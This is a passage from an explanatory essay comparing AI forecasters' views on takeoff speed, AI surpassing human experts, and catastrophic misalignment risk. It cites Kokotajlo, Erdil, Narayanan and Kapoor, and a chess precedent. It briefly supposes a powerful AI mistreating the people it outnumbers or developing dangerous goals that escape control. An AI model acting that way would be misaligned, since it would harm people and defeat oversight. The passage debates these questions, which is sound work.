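*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a real conversation with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, followed a similar pattern. Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, is sceptical that software improvements alone will cause an intelligence explosion. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure called for a serious plan. They still disagreed about how well AI would treat people if it greatly outnumbered and outperformed them, partly because they differed on whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of current AI is good evidence about much more powerful systems.

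Agreeing on a speed would not settle that question, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to its framing. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. If AI remains a tool, the important question is how its owners will treat people.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about the speed and scale of the change. People who agreed on direction and speed could still disagree about scale, including how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people who use simple software tools, either at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do these things and that skilled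 people are already near the limit.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since human forecasters have kept improving through better methods. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites chess as a precedent. After computers overtook the best players, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. That stopped being true around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards raw calculation much more than forecasting does. Their prediction can at least be tested by comparing AI with teams of trained forecasters on the same questions, and the result would be better evidence of whether control can last than another estimate of takeoff speed.

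The camps would also still disagree about how to act on a danger whose probability nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until they took more measurements. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 many people dismissed the risk of a pandemic because the case for it rested on unproven assumptions. Research into whether AI systems develop dangerous goals would help both sides, but they would still disagree about how much to do before the results came in.

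Agreeing on a slow takeoff might even sharpen that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning for a world beyond the one they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project thinks a danger 25 or even 100 years away can justify some preparation now. It points to antibiotic resistance, which built up over decades and would have been easier to limit if doctors had prescribed more carefully from the start.
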